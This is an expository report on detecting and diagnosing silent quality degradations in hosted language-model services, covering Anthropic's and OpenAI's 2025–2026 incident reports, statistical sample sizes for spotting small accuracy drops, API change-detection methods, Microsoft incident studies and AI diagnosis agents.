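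Anthropic could check this against better records. In a later reply to a user who had submitted five conversations, bcherny wrote that every request had asked for high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. The reply said that the turns in which Claude invented details, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This suggested that the model sometimes reasoned too little even at high effort. Anthropic's April report does not list this among its three causes, so the complaints may have had a fourth cause.

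### What the three signals would probably have shown

Neither of Anthropic's reports discusses confidence scores, attribution maps or drift statistics. The entries below are inferences from how each fault worked:

| Fault | Confidence score | Attribution map | Drift statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Unclear, since Anthropic does not say why answers got worse | Little help | Normal inputs, perhaps different outputs on the wrong servers |
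| Corrupted output | High for the wrong token | Little help | Unexpected characters in outputs |
| Most probable token dropped | Normal or very low, depending on which probability the system records | Little help | Perhaps more unusual words in outputs |
| Lower default effort | Probably normal | Little help | Shorter outputs |
| Reasoning cleared | Probably normal | No score for the missing reasoning | Less reasoning in the prompts the model receives |
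| Length instruction | Probably normal | Might highlight the instruction | Shorter outputs, as intended |

Confidence scores would have been least useful for catching the corrupted output. The servers output the wrong token because they had assigned it a high probability, so a score based on that probability would also have been high. An operator who reviewed only low-confidence answers would have missed these, even if the scores had been well calibrated before the fault.

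Whether a confidence score reveals the dropped token depends on which probability the system records. In the "Paris" example, the highest probability the model computed is still 95%, which looks normal even if the user receives "Lyon". The original probability of "Lyon" is 1%, which would be a clear warning, but it becomes 20% after the software rescales the remaining tokens. The words after "Lyon" may all have high probabilities, so an average over the whole answer could hide the one bad choice.

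An attribution map would show why the network gave "Lyon" its score, but the fault came later, when the software discarded "Paris". An engineer would also have to run the prompt again to make the map, and the fault might not recur. A map could not highlight the cleared reasoning either, because that reasoning was no longer in the input. The engineer would learn more by reading the prompt the model received.

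Output drift was probably the best of the three signals. Few English answers should contain Thai, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Shorter outputs are harder to interpret, because Anthropic expected both the lower effort and the length instruction to shorten them.

### How many answers it takes to see a small fault

Even if Anthropic had graded live answers, the misrouting would not have been noticeable in the overall average for weeks. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if their accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered average accuracy by 0.16 percentage points (0.008 × 20).

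Suppose an operator grades a random sample of $n$ answers before the change and another $n$ after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy, $d$ is the drop, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For $p = 0.6$ and $d = 0.0016$, the result is about 1.5 million graded answers in each period. Other comparisons need far fewer:

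| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Graded answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% of requests misrouted | 0.16 points | About 1,500,000 |
| Before and after, 16% of requests misrouted | 3.2 points | About 3,700 |
| Misrouted requests and correctly routed ones | 20 points | About 94 |

For the last comparison, the operator would need a record of which server answered each request and a reason to group answers by server. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the operator would have to look through about 12,000 requests to find 94 misrouted ones, but would need to grade only 188 answers in total.

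Outside observers have far fewer answers to work with. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, describes LiveNerf, a project that asks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day. To choose them, NinjaHawk tried 2,336 questions four times each. The model got about 97% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time, so those questions would be little use for detecting a small change. NinjaHawk kept the ones the model got right only some of the time.

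Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Each change from the first period has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the differences could easily be chance. NinjaHawk calculates that over ten days, LiveNerf can reliably detect only drops of about 6.6 points or more. That is about 40 times the 0.16-point drop in the misrouting example and twice the 3.2-point drop in its worst hour. The comparison slightly understates LiveNerf's sensitivity, because a fault would probably lower accuracy more on its borderline questions than on a typical set.

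NinjaHawk also made deliberate changes to see whether LiveNerf would notice:

| Change | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | About −23% |

Accuracy could not reliably reveal even the switch to an older model, but the number of tokens fell clearly each time. A customer who suspects that a company has lowered the reasoning effort could therefore start by counting tokens, which requires no labels. However, the count fell similarly with lower effort and with a different model, so it can't show which change happened.

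LiveNerf would probably have missed the other two faults of spring 2026. It sends separate questions, but the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions with an hour's pause. It also uses a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed prompts, which makes its results comparable from day to day but means it can't catch faults introduced by an update. Its labels are also imperfect. In a check of 80 questions, NinjaHawk found eight answers in the key that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

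Smaller tests are even noisier. In January 2026, users discussed another public tracker, which ran 50 programming tasks once a day. At 60% accuracy, each run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A researcher who had helped create SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In the same discussion, Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed that an update on January 26 had introduced a fault, which the team removed two days later. The tracker may not have detected this fault, since its daily score could have moved just as much by chance.

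### Sending the same short prompt every hour

A customer can also look for changes without grading any answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. They record the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens, and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two sets of requests. Because the prompt never changes, any lasting shift must come from the service.

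In tests on small open models, the method detected changes as small as one extra training step. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with \$146 and \$332 for two methods that analyse longer answers or more of them. But only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues tested provide these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of monitoring 189 services. They had earlier asked four companies about suspected changes, and none confirmed one.

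A later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the output tokens. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, so that a tiny change in the model alters which one ranks first. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the team found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced one of the models with a different one.

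These methods are much better at detecting a change that affects every request than one that affects only a few. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have none misrouted on about 82% of days. They also would not have detected the 2026 faults, because those were in Claude Code and related products and did not affect customers who sent prompts straight to the model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using an alarm to decide when to run a more expensive check.

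### OpenAI looks for one cause

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation that followed. The team saw no obvious problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to look into the complaints full-time.

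The engineers simplified the system to reduce the number of possible causes. They removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. All OpenAI staff moved to the setup that customers used. The team also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it, and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

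The team found several small problems but no large one that could explain a steady decline:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. The team had looked for links between hourly user retention and details of each request, such as the hardware and the program version.
- Long sessions caused errors. When a conversation fills the space available, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. Results got worse with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them.
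- A fault in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose sometimes made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.
- When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it.

The team also ruled out recent prompt changes and two extra line breaks that it found in the text sent to the model. Customers' setups had also become more complex and used more outside tools. Tibo concludes that several shifts in behaviour and smaller faults combined to cause the decline. That is plausible, but the team did not measure how much each one contributed.

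The investigation missed at least one serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes a security measure that OpenAI added to Codex at the end of September 2025. The measure made Codex, when it started, delete settings that tell other programs where to find shared code libraries. Programs that Codex ran on the user's computer could then fail to find their fast mathematical libraries and switch to much slower ones without an error message. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it.

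The first affected version appeared on October 1. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first affected version appeared. Its release notes confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked the developer. The engineer who wrote the fix said the measure had been a precaution, not a response to a known security problem.

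The October team had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first affected version. Those tests probably missed the fault because it appeared only on computers with certain library configurations. OpenAI's response-time measurements would also have missed it if they covered only its own servers, because the slow work happened on the customer's machine. Confidence scores and attribution maps would have looked normal, since the model's calculations were unaffected. Tibo's team saw Codex repeating tasks with longer and longer time limits. This fault may have caused some of those repeats, but neither account establishes that.

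### Several changes in the same fortnight

Both companies had trouble connecting complaints to a particular change. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains why, using the example of a system that looks up documents before it answers. Within two weeks, its operators rebuild the document index with a new embedding model, tighten a safety filter and edit the model's instructions. The answers get worse while response times and error rates stay normal. By the time complaints accumulate, the operators have three possible causes and no record of which versions produced each answer.

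They propose that the software label every response with the versions of the model, instructions, index, filter and settings that produced it. A monitor could then look for shifts in the responses, such as in their length or in how often the model refuses, and compare the timing with a log of changes. They write that no mainstream software for running models does either.

Version labels help only if some responses have one change without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator changes the instructions and the index, and accuracy depends on them as follows:

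| | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 80% | 60% |
| New instructions | 80% | 60% |

If all users get both changes on the same day, the operator sees accuracy fall from 80% to 60% and can't tell which change was responsible, even with a label on every response. If each change goes to a random half of users, all four combinations occur, and the operator can compare them and trace the drop to the index. With three changes there are eight combinations, so each has fewer responses and small effects are harder to detect.

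The order in which changes start and stop can also help separate their effects. Claude Code had a lower default effort level from March 4 to April 7 and the reasoning bug from March 26 to April 10, so each was present without the other for part of that time. In principle, an accurate daily measure of quality could have distinguished their effects. But the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and users could choose their own effort level, so an overall average would have mixed very different experiences.

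A business that rents its model can label and undo changes to its own instructions, index and filters, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that it can't restore an earlier version of the model that the supplier no longer offers. If quality drops just after the business edits its instructions, undoing the edit is a sensible way to test whether it caused the drop. If quality stays low, the supplier may have changed something on the same day.

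## Diagnosis times in Microsoft's AI incident records

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports each describe a handful of faults. Microsoft's incident system has records of far more, and three studies have used them. Chen and colleagues studied generative AI cloud services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models. Ranganathan and colleagues studied a platform that runs language, vision and speech models. In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the clusters of AI chips (GPUs) that Azure customers and Microsoft's own teams use for AI work.

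None of the three published diagnosis times, only mitigation times, which cover diagnosis and other steps such as waiting for the right team and making the repair.

| | Generative AI services | Model-running platform | GPU clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
| Incidents | Exact number withheld | 156, all of high severity | About 1,300 |
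| Who classified them | Two researchers | Five engineers | A language model, with checks by three engineers |
| Largest group | Degraded performance, 49.8% | Failures of the software that runs the model, 60% | GPU faults, 52% |
| Mitigation time | Average of 1.12 undisclosed units | Monthly medians of 6 to 8 hours | Median of 52.5 hours, mean of 83.0 |

### Generative AI services compared with other cloud services

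Chen and colleagues compared the generative AI incidents with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services:

| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average mitigation time (undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents ended by an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

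The study gives no detection times. Detection was probably slower for generative AI, because a customer has to run into a problem before reporting it, but we can't convert the 38.3% into hours. The monitoring was also immature, since 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview and teams had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service.

Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long for generative AI as for other services. The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, without explaining the difference. Some of the extra time was probably spent finding the right team. About 14% of the generative AI incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with about 9% of those reported by monitors. Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* explains that incidents often go to a team that did not cause them, because Azure has hundreds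 of services and hardly anyone can know them all.

A good alert can make diagnosis almost immediate. One monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour. It attached a list of error messages, including one about the application's expired secret keys, and a link to a troubleshooting guide. Teams mitigated incidents faster when such a guide was available, but guides tend to exist for familiar faults, which would be quicker to fix anyway.

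Engineers ended more than half of the incidents in other services with an improvised fix, such as limiting how many requests one customer could send, while generative AI incidents more often needed new settings, new code or more machines. A long mitigation time can also reflect low priority. Low-severity incidents took the longest because teams left them open.

### Mitigation times of up to 49 hours, and longer

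Ranganathan and colleagues sorted their 156 incidents by cause. If an incident had several causes, the engineers used the one mentioned first in its summary.

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Common examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that loads and runs the model | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, too little memory or computing power |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty deployment templates, bad machines |
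| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong information in request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faulty rollouts, misconfigured alerts |

Monitors detected 115 of the incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, groups the same incidents by what the engineers did next. In 75 cases they changed nothing, because the problem was temporary or had fixed itself, and monitors had detected 61 of these. Monitors detected 54 (67%) of the 81 incidents that needed some action. The 74% figure therefore slightly overstates how well monitors detect faults that someone has to fix.

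The follow-up also gives mitigation times by month:

| Hours to mitigation | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 75th percentile | 32 | 49 | 12 |

The 75th percentile for May was 49 hours, so about a quarter of that month's incidents took at least that long, although the follow-up's summary gives times of "up to 49 hours". With an average of 52 incidents a month, only about 13 lie above the 75th percentile, so a few difficult ones could change that percentile substantially.

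Ranganathan and colleagues argue that manual mitigation, not detection, causes the delay. They cite the 28% of incidents that needed a hotfix, a change to code or settings that engineers must write and test during the incident. They also link the long times to growing demand, but the platform generated 27% more text in June than in April, and June had the shortest times of the three months.

The papers' main argument is plausible, but the published times can't confirm it. Both papers define separate detection and diagnosis times and describe analysing them, but they publish figures only for mitigation. Suppose one incident goes unnoticed for 40 hours, then takes one hour to diagnose and eight to fix. In another, a monitor raises an alarm at once, but engineers need 40 hours to find the cause and nine to fix it. Both incidents have a mitigation time of 49 hours, but better monitoring would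 help with the first and better diagnosis with the second.

### GPU faults and days of waiting

Incidents in the GPU clusters took much longer to mitigate, partly because diagnosis needs both details of the customer's task, which Microsoft can't see, and information about the hardware, which customers can't inspect. Yang and colleagues looked at ten incidents from each of several causes and found that customers had described the same cause in about five to eight clearly different ways. Engineers then had to ask for more details or run tests to reproduce the fault.

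The symptoms can also suggest the wrong cause. One customer reported an error that seemed to come from a broken GPU. Rebooting cleared the error, but it came back when training resumed. The cause was two mismatched versions of the GPU's driver software.

Yang and colleagues built a diagnosis tool, also called TSGuard, that customers can run before they contact Microsoft. It works in three stages:

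1. It looks for similar past incidents and runs the checks that would confirm the same cause.
2. If that fails, a language model works through a tree of known causes, running checks along the way and going back when they rule a cause out.
3. If no known cause fits, the model uses the results so far to suggest others.

On the 208 most recent incidents with a known cause, TSGuard found the right cause for about 180 (86%) on average. Its checks took 304 seconds, while running every available check took 830 seconds. The difference is just under nine minutes, or about 0.3% of the median mitigation time of 52.5 hours.

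The tool could save far more time if it spares a customer several rounds of questions, but the team didn't measure mitigation times with the tool in use. It also helps least with the slowest incidents. The 28 incidents it failed to diagnose in one run had a median mitigation time of 122.6 hours. Even after a correct diagnosis, the customer has to wait for Microsoft to repair its own systems.

The tool needs Microsoft's own records, as one network error shows. The language model GPT-4o attributed the error to a broken high-speed network card. Microsoft's engineers knew that on this type of machine the device named in the error was an ordinary Ethernet card, which the customer had added to a list by mistake. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably reason better, but it would still lack the wiring details of a particular Microsoft machine unless someone supplied them.

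### Incidents in which the answers got worse

Most of these incidents stopped or slowed a service. Confidence scores, attribution maps and drift statistics have little to offer when a GPU has broken or requests time out, so the mitigation times can't be read as the cost of poor AI signals. The relevant failures are the ones in which the service keeps running but its answers get worse, and the three studies contain few of them:

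| Study | Incidents with invalid outputs |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 14.5% of high-severity incidents (10.7% poor answers, 3.8% faulty content filters) |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | About 5 of 156, or 3% |
| Yang and colleagues | No such category |

Even the five in the middle row may not be silent failures. Ranganathan and colleagues list an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails, for every one of the 156 incidents. A server that returns a fluent wrong answer reports success, so the incident would have no error code. In one of their case studies, a speech model under heavy load produced malformed output, and the incident showed up as errors because other software couldn't read that output.

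None of the studies gives a separate mitigation time for invalid outputs. Chen and colleagues explain that these outputs are hard to diagnose because faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse can all cause the same strange answer. A damaged GPU, for example, can make a model produce gibberish.

Many failures of this kind probably never reach the records. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system that runs language-model agents. Its 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of its silent failures. The best way to detect them was to have a person use the product, so the team set aside half an hour a week for this. A failure that nobody spots this way gets no incident ticket, and therefore no mitigation time.

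Bajaj lists detection times for public AI failures, many of them silent, but these can't fill the gap in Microsoft's figures because they are labels assigned from public records rather than measurements. The medians for four of the five types of failure are whole numbers of days, which suggests that the times are rough estimates.

### Do weak signals slow diagnosis?

Microsoft's records are a poor test of the plausible idea that operators would diagnose bad answers faster if the three signals were more informative. The studies don't report whether engineers looked at any of the signals during an incident.

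We can at least check whether bad answers could explain why generative AI incidents take longer. Suppose the 14.5% with invalid outputs were responsible for the whole difference, and the other 85.5% took 0.65 units, the average for other services. The invalid outputs would then have to average

$$\frac{1.12 - 0.855 \times 0.65}{0.145} \approx 3.9$$

units, six times as long as an ordinary incident. That is possible, but the newer services, the weaker monitors and the slower repairs are likelier explanations for most of the difference. The calculation is rough, since the 14.5% comes from high-severity incidents only.

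Chen and colleagues come closest to discussing the three signals in their list of ways to detect invalid outputs. The list includes asking the model to judge its own answer, which resembles stated confidence, and checking whether repeated answers agree, which resembles semantic entropy. They consider none of the methods cheap or fully effective. This fits the idea that weak signals slow operators down, but doesn't show by how much.

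A direct test would give engineers the same incidents to diagnose, along with the usual logs and records of recent changes. A random half of the engineers would also see confidence scores, attribution maps or drift statistics. The researchers would record how long each engineer took to name the right cause and how often they settled on a wrong one. Some cases should contain no fault, because a signal that speeds up real diagnoses could also lead engineers to look for problems that don't exist.

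Such a trial would need to be fairly large, because incident times vary so much. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the number of diagnoses needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

where $r$ is the typical time with the signals divided by the typical time without them. The other two numbers again stand for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The mean and median for the GPU clusters imply a variance of about 0.92. If diagnosis times vary as much as those mitigation times, a trial would need about 170 diagnoses per group to detect a 25% saving, and about 30 to detect a halving. Comparing engineers on the same incidents would lower these numbers, since much of the variation comes from some incidents being harder than others.

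No published study appears to have compared how long people take to diagnose a fault with and without confidence scores, attribution maps or drift statistics. Most experiments with planted faults recorded ratings or accuracy instead of time, and the few that recorded time gave explanations to every participant, so they had no comparison group.

The best evidence of time savings comes from using drift statistics to detect problems. Uber's *D3* (2023) describes a system that monitors columns of data separately for each city, looking for changes such as a rise in missing values. Before Uber had this system, one part of the fare was missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities for 45 days before a data scientist noticed. Uber reports that the system detects problems in two days on average. Its claim that detection is more than 20 times faster seems to compare that average with the single 45-day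 incident, which may have been unusually slow. Someone also still had to find the cause, which was an experiment in the app that had changed how it recorded fares.

Meta has simulated the diagnosis of a related problem, faulty input features in AI models. This was the most complex of three scenarios in *DrP* (2025), which compares the steps an on-call engineer takes with and without a platform that runs investigations automatically. With the platform, the engineer's only step was reading the results. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 4 to 20, with the larger savings in more complex cases. But the comparison doesn't measure time, and the platform automates the whole investigation instead of adding one signal to it.

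### AI agents that help with diagnosis

Several companies now use AI agents to look for causes during an incident. Trials of these agents come closer to the test described above, though they also mostly concern infrastructure.

*Causely* (2026) reports a test by a company that sells software for tracing causes between the parts of a system. AI agents investigated the same fault with and without the software's information. Over 72 runs, some of them on a healthy system, the information cut the average time to diagnose the fault by 63% and raised accuracy from 75% to 100%. Without it, some agents used up to seven times as much time and text on the healthy system as on the faulty one, because nothing in the raw data showed that the system was healthy. This is the right kind of comparison, but the investigators weren't people, and the company was testing its own product.

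*KRCA* (2026) gives a rare figure for diagnosis time alone. Engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou took about 52 minutes on average to locate the cause of failures between 2024 and October 2025. The company then introduced an agent, which identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergencies. *KRCA* reports that this substantially reduced the work of diagnosis, but gives no new average time. In the other 18% of emergencies, an engineer who trusted the agent could have lost time. *ARGUS* (2026) asked six on-call engineers whether a similar agent made them faster, which measures their impressions rather than their times.

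*Diviner* (2026) has the largest set of real incidents, with several thousand. When engineers used its agent, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third of what it was when they did not. Engineers may have turned to the agent for the kinds of incident it handles well, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the agent.

Comparing teams is more informative. Incidents with the agent took about 52% less time on teams whose experts had written it instructions about their own systems, and zero to 10% less on teams without such instructions. Teams that write good instructions may also be better organised in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the benefit came from the experts' knowledge. The work engineers did before mitigation fell by only about 15%, so much of the time saved may have been time spent waiting.

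At the company studied in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), on-call engineers are supposed to update their written procedures after an incident, but nobody enforces this, and fixing active faults takes priority. In the study, an agent asked eight engineers for these updates, and the engineers reviewed its proposed changes and made the decisions.
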